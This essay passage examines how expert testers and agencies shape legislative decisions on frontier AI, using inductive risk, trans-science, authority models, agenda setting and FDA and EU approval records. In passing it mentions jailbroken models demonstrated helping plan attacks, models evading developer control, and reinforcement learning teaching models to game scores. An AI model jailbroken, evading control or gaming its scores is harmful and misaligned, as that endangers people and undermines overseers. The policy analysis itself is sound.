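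The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas extended the argument from that final decision to the work that leads up to it. Her main example is a 1978 study, which regulators relied on heavily, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years.

She starts with the choice of method. A stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms but more missed harms. Reducing both requires a better experiment, and a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

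Pathologists counted tumours on the same slides of female rats' livers three times. At the middle dose of dioxin, they found tumours in 20 of 50 rats in 1978, 27 of 50 in a 1980 review for the EPA, and 9 of 50 in a 1990 review that the paper industry requested. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted, and described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because an expert would recognise other damage in the livers of the heavily dosed rats.

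Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the untreated rats, which could mean the dose was harmless. But a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a one-in-a-hundred effect, and an effect of that size matters in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

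The slides are good evidence that experts' borderline calls can change a regulation, but weaker evidence about motive, because toxicologists had revised their categories for liver growths in the 1980s and some of the fall from 27 to 9 may be ordinary scientific correction. Douglas argues that anyone who has to make such a call, and can foresee the consequences of each kind of mistake, ought to take them into account. She does not accuse the pathologists of bias. She also says that wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is, and that the consequences of an error hardly matter when the chance of making it is tiny. On her account, values matter most where the evidence is thin and a mistake would have serious consequences. Tests of a newly trained frontier model usually meet both conditions.

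### Jeffrey's reply, with numbers

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, attacked Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. A physician wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch contains no live virus might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who "accepts" the batch cannot serve both of them. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the physician and the vet can each decide based on what is at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act.

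This is an attractive arrangement for a legislature, since it gives experts the numbers and keeps the values for elected members. A release decision shows how it would work. Suppose a regulator must either delay a model or let it out. Call the probability that release would cause serious harm p, and assume that a delay would prevent the harm. Let c be the cost of a needless delay and m the cost of missing the harm. Delay turns out to be a waste only if the model was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Release turns out badly only if the harm occurs, so its expected cost is p × m. Delay is the better choice when

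p × m > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to p > c / (c + m).

Suppose testers estimate p at 4% and a needless delay would cost $0.5 billion. The table shows the result for two opinions about how bad the harm would be.

| Cost of missing the harm (m) | Cut-off for p | Expected cost of delay | Expected cost of release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | about 1% | $0.48 billion | $2 billion | Delay |
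| $5 billion | about 9% | $0.48 billion | $0.2 billion | Release |

The testers' finding is the same in both rows but supports opposite advice. If they leave out the 4% and report only that the model is "unsafe", that advice is right only if m is above $12 billion, the value at which the two choices cost the same, while "safe" is right only if m is below it. By choosing either word, the testers judge how costly the harm would be, perhaps without noticing, and a minister who receives only the word cannot work out the probability or the cost they assumed. If the cost of delay is also in dispute, the testers are judging how the two costs compare. Calling a 4% risk "unsafe" implies that missing the harm would be more than 24 times as bad as delaying for nothing.

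The formula is crude. It puts a dollar value on deaths and assumes that a delay works perfectly. It also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A developer and its customers would bear the losses from a needless delay, but the victims of a cyberattack might never have used the model. These simplifications are further reasons for an elected member, not a tester, to choose m.

### Where the 4% comes from

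Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and that accepting it requires a value judgement, as accepting any hypothesis does. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities or about anything else. But he considered the objection one of the weightiest against his view, and admitted that the difficulties he faced might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his account did not resemble science as people know it. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

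How much Rudner's point matters to a legislature depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the testers report a range of 2% to 8%, the range lies between the two cut-offs in the table, and the advice still depends entirely on m. If they report 0.5% to 15%, the range extends beyond both cut-offs, and where the testers chose to end it may matter as much as the minister's opinion of the harm.

Climate scientists have more experience with this problem than AI evaluators do. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker discusses the philosopher Eric Winsberg's argument that social values influence the probabilities scientists estimate. He argues that modellers have spent decades choosing which physical processes to represent, and in what order, partly according to which predictions they thought important. Nobody can now trace all those choices and correct for them.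 Parker replies that modellers made many of the choices for practical reasons, such as already having code for one process and not for another. She adds that scientists can report coarser estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for any probability from 66% to 100%, so a finding would often stay in the same band under a somewhat different set of models.

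Coarser estimates reduce the influence of values but, as Parker accepts, do not remove it, because somebody must still judge that the band is reliable enough to publish. She also describes experts who publish precise probabilities that they would not defend as a full account of what they know. They do so partly because the methods for producing them already exist and the results look rigorous. An AI evaluator asked by a minister for a single percentage would be under similar pressure.

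Douglas gives Jeffrey a more damaging answer, which is that scientists have already chosen a method, thrown out doubtful data and classified the borderline cases by the time they state a probability. The decision-maker never sees those choices and so cannot adjust for them. A cancer risk based on the 1980 reading of the rat slides would differ from one based on the 1990 reading, but a minister would see only a number in either case. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion, arguing that advisers must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons.

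Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that scientists cannot exclude the influence of outside values on what they accept but should minimise it. This is probably the most useful position for a regulator. Testers who report a probability, a range and the choices that most affected the result have still made some value judgements, but they leave far more of the decision to the legislature than testers who report a verdict.

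### Questions that no test can settle

Some of the numbers that the formula needs may be impossible to obtain. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that science cannot answer. One example in his paper *Science and Trans-Science* is the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standard-setters had thought acceptable for the public, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half of one per cent. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

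Weinberg's other main example is a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimated its probability by listing the ways that components could fail and combining the known failure rates, which gave figures of around one in ten million per reactor per year. He distrusted these figures because nobody could prove that the list was complete. Nobody could check the result either, since that might mean running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Estimates of how likely a new AI model is to cause a disaster have the same two weaknesses. Testers cannot list every way that people might misuse the model, and they cannot release it a thousand times to count how often a disaster follows.

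Weinberg also called other kinds of question trans-scientific. Social scientists cannot predict what one individual will do, because people vary too much. Scientists cannot determine through research which fields most deserve money, because that is a question about value. Putting all of these under one name is a weakness in his scheme, since only the question about funding is a policy judgement in the sense used here. The mutation rate in irradiated mice, for example, is a question of fact even if no one can afford to measure it.

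A letter to the journal that published Weinberg's essay, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, called for separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. This distinction matters for AI because, as Khan notes, researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI that improves itself. Congress can fund research and set temporary rules if better methods are a few years away, but if they are never coming, waiting for them means deciding to do nothing.

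Weinberg wanted scientists to first answer every question they could. He favoured adversary procedures for the trans-scientific questions that remained. These are formal hearings in which opposing sides present evidence and cross-examine each other before someone with the power to decide. He had in mind the boards that licensed American nuclear reactors. He left pure questions of value to politics. He applied this division to the argument about supersonic airliners. Experts already agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. They still disputed the effect of the exhaust on the ozone layer, which might benefit from a hearing, and politicians would decide whether to build the aircraft.

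The legal scholar Harold Green objected that members of the public at reactor hearings usually knew less than the company applying for the licence. Weinberg answered that the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff had examined each application closely before the hearing. A hearing on a frontier model would need a similar staff, because otherwise only the developer would have studied the model at length.

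### Who draws the line

Jeffrey and Weinberg both expected to sort the questions first and then send each to the right people. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that the work could be divided so neatly. In a 1963 essay, he described three models of how experts and politicians work together. The essay appeared in English in *Toward a Rational Society* (1970), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* describes as partly a critique of technocratic structures in universities and politics.

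In the decisionist model, which Habermas associated with Max Weber, politicians choose the goals and experts find the means. Jeffrey's proposal fits this model well, because testers supply the 4% and ministers supply m. In the technocratic model, experts work out what the situation requires, and politicians keep little more than the formal right to agree. Testers who report only "unsafe" push a government toward this model. Habermas preferred a pragmatist model, in which politicians and experts keep questioning each other and the public can follow and join in. Politicians learn what is possible and revise their goals, and experts then study different questions as a result.

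A good practical reason to prefer the pragmatist model is that a legislator can hardly put a value on m before a specialist has explained what a successful attack on a power grid or a hospital network would involve. Weinberg similarly wrote that ends and means are "hardly separable". But the model requires the public to be able to see the discussion, and classified testing prevents that.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examined the committees of scientists that advise the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration. She found that the advisers negotiate with agency officials over which questions count as science and which as policy, and that the outcome can differ from one case to the next. The label matters because a question that everyone calls scientific is hard for a politician to reopen, while an agency head can more easily overrule the committee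 on one that everyone calls policy. Jasanoff thought that this negotiation often helped, because it produced advice that both scientists and officials would support.

The IPCC conducts part of this negotiation formally. Governments go through its summaries for policymakers line by line with the scientists who wrote them. The scientists also use standard terms for confidence and likelihood, which the panel has developed over time to cover different kinds of knowledge and agreement (O'Reilly, *Uncertainty*). They still find their role awkward. Gundersen interviewed some of them for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they regard value-free science as an ideal to aim for, but that this ideal is in tension with their views about their own moral responsibility and their wish to be useful to policymakers.

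The line between technical and policy judgement is still useful even though, as Jasanoff found, people negotiate where it falls. They can negotiate it well or badly, and outsiders can judge the result only if they know it was negotiated. When a federal tester and a developer privately decide which risks to measure, a member of Congress who later reads the test results may not realise that they made a choice.

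### Can one agency hold the expertise?

If technical and policy judgements are this hard to separate, it matters whether one body could be competent at both. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published by the free-market R Street Institute in 2023 while senators were discussing a licensing agency, argues that no single body could be. It grants that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. But it argues that the risks of AI in policing or transport have little in common with its risks in music or gaming, and that dozens of agencies already understand those fields. In R Street's view, an agency in charge of every use of AI would have to regulate the whole economy, and would become a "shadow legislator" that replaced Congress instead of helping it. R Street also expects the leading AI companies to capture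 such an agency and use it against smaller rivals.

In terms of the formula, this is an argument that testers can learn about a model's abilities centrally, while the costs of delay and of harm depend on how people use it. It is persuasive against a regulator for all AI, but less so against one that deals only with frontier models and a short list of severe harms, because its officials would not need to judge uses such as music. Khan agrees that a narrow mandate is, in principle, easier to administer, but warns that two of the four dangers on OpenAI's list, loss of control and self-improvement, are the ones that nobody has an accepted way to measure. A narrow agency would therefore need to know about fewer subjects, but it would start with some of the hardest technical questions.

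Timing is another reason not to leave everything to existing agencies. A company releases a general-purpose model once, for all uses. The transport regulator can judge what the model does in a car and the medical regulator what it does in a clinic, but neither can judge the release as a whole. When Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, every kind of customer lost them on the same day. Somebody has to add up the losses across all those customers, and without a central body it will be the developer or a cabinet secretary who has little time to decide.

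R Street's objection still partly applies here. Security specialists at a frontier regulator would know a great deal about m, because they specialise in cyberattacks and weapons, but much less about c, which depends on what a month's delay costs hospitals, software firms and schools. Without outside help, they might delay too often. They would need figures from the agencies that R Street wants to rely on, and they could get them without handing those agencies the decision.

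R Street's argument depends on the phrase "policy expertise", which also combines technical knowledge of a field with judgement about which trade-offs to accept. Officials at a transport agency know how vehicles fail and what repairs cost, but they cannot work out from this how many deaths to accept in return for cheaper cars. R Street comes close to admitting this when it criticises compulsory audits of algorithms, arguing that there is no scientifically correct way to rank privacy, safety and accuracy. If auditors have no such method, the dozens of existing agencies don't either. Their authority to make such trade-offs comes from statutes in which Congress told them, however vaguely, what to protect.

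## How expert preparation comes to decide the outcome

Legislators can hold the final vote on a decision and still not control its outcome. By the time they vote, other people have usually run the tests, drafted the text and dropped the alternatives, and members may have too little time or knowledge to do anything except approve. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes from administrative law two conditions that make this a problem. An agency knows more than the legislature that created it, and it sometimes wants something different. Both conditions are needed, because an agency's extra knowledge would simply help legislators if it wanted exactly what they want, and they could correct the agency if they knew as much as it did.

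### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They mostly had companies in mind, where directors often approve whatever the executives propose. But they also remark that a country's president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

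In their model, an overseer and an expert must choose one of several projects, which all look the same until somebody studies them. At least one would be very bad for the overseer, so she will not pick at random. She becomes fully informed with probability E, and the expert with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the expert recommends. If only the expert is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. The expert's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

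Suppose a legislative committee is informed one time in ten and its expert agency eight times in ten. The first two columns of figures show what happens if the committee is informed twice as often and the agency's rate stays the same.

| | E = 0.1, e = 0.8 | E = 0.2, e = 0.8 | E = 0.2, e = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee makes its own choice | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Agency's proposal prevails | 72% | 64% | 57% |
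| Nobody is informed and nothing happens | 18% | 16% | 23% |

Even if the committee doubles E, perhaps by doubling its technical staff, the agency still gets its way in 64% of cases. The last column shows the model's main twist, which is that closer supervision also gives the agency less reason to learn. The agency benefits from learning only when the committee stays uninformed, since an informed committee ignores the recommendation. If the cost of the agency's effort rises with the square of that effort, doubling E reduces e from 0.8 to about 0.71.

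Whether closer supervision helps the committee depends on how often the committee and its experts would choose the same project. If they agree half the time, closer supervision raises the committee's chance of getting its preferred project from 46% to 48%. If they agree nine times in ten, it lowers that chance from 75% to 71%. The break-even point is agreement in about two cases out of three, before counting the resources the extra supervision takes. A legislature that knows it can trust its experts' aims may therefore do better to leave them alone.

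Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes, and more checking always improves behaviour. An AI regulator's work includes both kinds of task. Audits of whether testers ran the experiments they reported need not discourage them from running more. But if a committee keeps overruling testers about what is worth investigating, they may stop looking for new problems.

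Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if an uninformed overseer can verify the expert's evidence, she can withhold approval until he has shown her enough to rule out the projects that would harm her. Otherwise her approval may be little more than a formality. Caputo suggests letting AI systems that help to govern AI work out the thresholds for risk evaluations, while an accountable human accepts or rejects the result. That person would have formal authority, but little real authority without the time and skill to examine the proposed thresholds.

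The model also assumes that the overseer listens to the expert, and in June 2026 the US government apparently did not. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to restrict it, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judges it more influential. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so its expertise can reach the person making the decision.

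### Control of the agenda

A drafter can gain power over a decision even when everybody is equally well informed. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a "setter" who makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a majority refuses, voters get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance.

In a simple model, AI rules lie on a line, with 0 as the strictness the legislature wants. Positive numbers are stricter and negative numbers laxer, and the legislature's members care only about the distance from 0. The agency that drafts the rules wants 7. If refusing its draft leaves the industry almost unregulated, at −8, members will accept 7 because it is closer to 0 than −8. If refusing leaves the rules at −3, the agency can get at most 3, because members will reject anything stricter. The agency gets more in the first case only because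 the alternative is worse for the legislature.

The absence of a rule therefore strengthens whoever drafts the first one, provided that legislators think the absence is dangerous. Members who are content with an unregulated industry lose nothing by rejecting the draft. Members of Congress who want regulation currently risk less by rejecting it because California, New York and Illinois have their own laws. But the FRONTIER Act targets those laws and would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If it passed, members who disliked the new regulator's first draft rules could no longer count on the states to regulate instead.

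The best evidence for the model comes from school budgets in Oregon. Each year, districts needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, based on their 1916 spending plus 6% a year. In many districts the limit was zero or close to it, so refusing a budget risked leaving schools with hardly any money. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would spend more than those with a generous limit. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed every district at least its previous year's spending if voters refused. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited school boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat. This is a good test of the model because the safety net changed the fallback while leaving the boards in charge of the proposals.

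Voters in a referendum cannot amend what is on the ballot, but legislators can often amend a bill, which puts them in a much stronger position than Oregon's voters. A legislator first has to know what is missing from the text, however. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover the containment of models. In this case, a public incident drew attention to what was missing.

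Romer and Rosenthal concluded that proposals then popular in Congress, which would have made agencies justify federal programmes from zero every five years, could strengthen the agencies. Members might hope to discipline an agency by threatening to let its programme end. But if the programme is too important to end, the threat works in the agency's favour, and a committee swamped with reviews will accept a great deal to avoid that outcome. For important programmes, Romer and Rosenthal preferred a fallback above zero. Congress could do the same for AI by writing a modest interim rule into the statute that applies whenever members reject the regulator's proposal.

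### Why advice can be vague

An expert who disagrees with a decision-maker may also slant the advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an expert reports, in effect, only the range in which the truth lies. The ranges can be narrower, and the advice more useful, when the two sides want similar things.

Suppose a tester knows how risky a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a minister wants a response that matches the risk. The tester wants a response 10 points stronger. If the minister believed exact figures, the tester would add 10 to each one. The minister would expect this and subtract 10, so the tester would add more, and soon the minister could learn nothing from the figures. Reports in broad categories can still be credible. If every level of risk is equally likely, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between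 the response it wants and the one it gets, the tester can report "low" for risks below 30 and "high" for the rest. The minister answers "low" with a response of 15 and "high" with 65, the middle of each range. A tester who finds a risk of exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, and so gains nothing by lying.

The tester could credibly use up to five categories if the two sides differed by only 2 points, but the minister would learn nothing if they differed by 25 or more. A legislator therefore has a reason to ask why a report stops at "moderate risk". Climate scientists use broad categories because their evidence is uncertain, but a tester might use them to influence the response, and the reader cannot tell which from the words alone. This is less of a problem if the testers hand over their records and someone working for the legislature can read them, because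 the model applies to claims that the reader cannot check.

Disclosure also has a limit, because experts choose what to find out. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015), the expert must spend resources to gather information before giving advice. An expert who would withhold a finding has no reason to gather it, and may not study the question. A committee that asks for everything the testers found could therefore get a complete and honest account of too few tests.

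### From preparation to decision

Legislators can choose only among options they have heard of. Congress has little technical staff of its own for AI, and Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes it as dependent on lobbyists, the executive branch and a few experts whose independence varies. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in separate classified sessions, according to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Members of the committee also watched a demonstration of how jailbroken models might help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger afterwards called it "very scary" and said the models needed guardrails. A demonstration of a model evading its developer's control might have led him to favour a different remedy. Someone had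 to decide which danger the members would see, though there is no sign that the presenters meant to steer the committee.

#### Which measurements exist

A law can limit only what people can measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means a better model. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

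A limit on loss alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its stronger model, o3. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news story about the exchange, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of general capability (137 against 149). Such a limit might also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to raise their scores in unwanted ways. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on Pachocki's proposal, adds that companies divide text into units differently and train on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Whoever wrote the rules for converting between them would help to decide which company reached the limit first.

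In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its computing power. Publishing these figures gives outsiders new information. But a legislature that wanted to regulate development inside AI companies would, for now, be choosing mainly among measures devised by the companies, using data the companies hold.

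#### Deadlines

Aghion and Tirole show that an overseer with less time checks proposals less carefully and is more likely to rubber-stamp them. Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to set up their testing scheme, which left little time for anyone to propose a different test and have it taken seriously.

The FRONTIER Act would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including one setting minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The EPA took three years to change one number in its air quality standard, so a new office would need to borrow heavily to finish in six months, most obviously from the frameworks developers have already written. Congress still has good reason to set deadlines, because an agency that never finishes leaves members with the fallback.

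Experts can also create urgency by submitting a proposal late. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an expert whose aims match the overseer's has no reason to do this. A late proposal may therefore deserve closer attention than an early one, although legislators usually have less time to examine it.

#### Secrecy

The classified cyber test is hard for outsiders to question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres with secure facilities and no financial stake in the result. As CBS News reported, neither the government nor the developers currently have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

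The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre's staff kept testing models and advising agencies, so the executive branch still had information that legislators had lost. Keeping some results secret is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. That reason does not obviously apply to the threshold itself, or to a summary of how often testers found serious problems.

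Trade secrets can have the same effect without a government order. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's report, which also appeared in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

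METR was unusually candid about what it had to leave out. A member of Congress who reads its report at least learns that the evidence allowed several interpretations and that METR chose among them. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact trade secrets from the reports they publish about new models, but the private verifiers it would create could see the unredacted versions.

#### Early choices that are costly to undo

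The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a power to raise that number by rule but mentions none to lower it, so the regulator may be unable to correct a threshold that proves too high. The drafters seem to have expected training to keep using more computing power, and to have thought the main danger was covering too many small developers.

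In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and raises concerns about what this means for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. If so, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under the bill, but a company that matched Anthropic's mid-sized models and never trained a bigger one would not be covered, however capable its products were.

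Congress could fix this before enactment by changing one number, the threshold. Afterwards, lowering it would take a new statute, which companies below the threshold would have a strong reason to oppose. Regulators and developers would also have built their registers, audits and budgets around the old figure. Replacing computing power as the measure would be even harder than changing the number.

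### Experts who anticipate the legislature

The main objection to this argument is that experts may propose only what they expect legislators to want, so approval does not prove that the experts are in charge. Agency staff listen to hearings, remember which ideas went badly last time and drop those they expect to fail. From outside, a legislature with this much control over its experts looks much like one that approves whatever they send.

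One way to measure an expert's real authority is to count how often the overseer overrules him. Aghion and Tirole warn that this count needs correcting for self-censorship, since an expert will not propose what he knows will fail. The agenda model shows why the correction matters. The agency that wants 7 proposes 7 when the fallback is −8, but proposes 3 when the fallback is −3. The legislature approves both proposals, so approval rates alone cannot show that it moved the agency by four points in the second case and not at all in the first.

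A change in what the legislature wants would be more revealing. If an agency's proposals shift soon after an election, before anybody has overruled it, its staff are probably anticipating the new members. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but a shift then would be hard to interpret because agency staff also have to anticipate the President, who can dismiss most of their leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successors have a strong reason to guess what the White House wants, which may differ from what Congress wants.

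Anticipation also requires legislators to have wishes that an expert can guess. Most members of Congress want to prevent an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, and any competent agency knows this. Few have a view on whether a threshold should be based on computing operations or pretraining loss, or on how many harmless models a cyber test may delay. On those questions, even an expert who wants to follow the legislature has to decide on its behalf.

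## Telling rubber-stamping from justified deference

A high approval rate cannot show who is in control, because experts drop proposals they expect the approver to reject. It is better to judge an approval by what would have happened if the recommendation had been faulty. The approver was rubber-stamping if they would still have approved it despite a fault they were there to catch.

Which faults count depends on the approver's job. Members of Congress are there to notice that a threshold accepts more risk than they intended, that a draft rule goes beyond the statute, or that nobody independent has checked a test of a model's hacking ability. They aren't expected to find a programming error in that test. Leaving the programming to the testers is justified deference if members have good and checkable reason to think the testers reliable on that question, for example because outsiders have repeated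 a sample of earlier tests and got the same results. Members who defer in this way will sometimes approve a wrong finding, but they would stop deferring if the repeat tests began to give different results.

### What a 95% approval rate leaves out

Suppose two committees each receive 1,000 recommendations and approve 950. The first reads them all. Its experts are good, so only 50 recommendations are faulty, and it refuses 45 of those along with five sound ones that it misunderstands. The second reads none of them. Its experts are worse, and 300 of their recommendations are faulty. It refuses 50 for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a lobbyist's complaint, so on average 15 of those are faulty.

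| | Committee that reads | Committee that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, all recommendations | 95% | 95% |
| Approval rate, sound recommendations | 99.5% | 95% |
| Approval rate, faulty recommendations | 10% | 95% |
| Number of faulty recommendations approved | 5 | 285 |

The two committees differ in how often they approve faulty recommendations, but nobody can calculate that rate without knowing which recommendations were faulty. Usually the faults are found only when a second reviewer checks the recommendations or an accident exposes them.

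Good oversight can also raise the overall approval rate, making a committee look more like a rubber stamp. If the first committee's experts learn from its reviews to correct their mistakes before submitting recommendations, the number of faulty ones might fall from 50 to 5, and the committee would then approve about 99%.

### The FDA and its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a panel of outside specialists to vote on a drug before it decides whether to approve it. The vote does not bind the agency, which has its own scientists and can disagree on technical grounds. The FDA's record of following or rejecting these votes is therefore a useful benchmark for an approver that can check the advice it receives.

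Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA's actions as of 30 November 2022 matched 262 of 298 advisory committee votes (88%) from 2010 to 2021. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time.

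The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is usually stricter or more lenient when it departs from its advisers' votes. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, a report on the earlier study from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, says the FDA was stricter in 75% of disagreements. The later study, by Daval and colleagues, found that it was usually more lenient. Most of the difference is probably because the earlier study stopped following each drug after a year. In the later study's data on new drugs, a year after the vote the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that the advisers supported and had approved 8 that they opposed, so it was stricter in 73% of disagreements. By November 2022, leaving out votes that a later vote replaced, those numbers were 5 and 20, so it was more lenient in 80%.

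In some of those 20 approvals, the FDA plainly overruled its advisers. The panels voted to wait for clinical trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived. Other approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had new evidence. The FDA rarely called the panel back to review it, so nobody knows whether the advisers would have changed their minds.

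An 88% match shows that the FDA does not follow its advisers automatically, but they may not have influenced the decisions that matched their advice. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on panels that it has organised to favour the decision it wants. The agency also chooses when to ask for advice, and held 50 meetings in 2012 but 18 in 2021. The figures do not count changes that a company made to its application before the vote, and the researchers could not systematically compare the uses that the FDA approved for new drugs with those the advisers had in mind.

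### Votes in Brussels

The European Commission writes many of the detailed measures that put EU laws into effect. Before it adopts one, it usually has to consult a committee of officials from the member states. The Commission's report *on the working of committees in 2023* (2024) counts 2,039 opinions from these committees in 2023. Only one, on how to label two new food ingredients, was negative, and the Commission withdrew that draft. In 31 cases the committee gave "no opinion", meaning neither side had a sufficient majority.

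The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains that, under the most common procedure, a negative opinion blocks a draft, but the Commission can usually go ahead after "no opinion". In 2023 the Commission took 22 disputed drafts to an appeal committee, which gave no opinion on any of them. The Commission adopted all 22, including one that renewed the EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate.

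These numbers show that governments almost never used their veto, but not how often they got a draft changed. The Commission chairs the meetings and can revise its text until the vote. An official who sees that a draft will fail can rewrite it, and the record will then show only the positive opinion on the new version. Outsiders might learn more from how each country voted, but the Commission has resisted releasing those votes. In June 2023 the EU's General Court annulled one such refusal because the Commission had not shown that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, and the Commission appealed.

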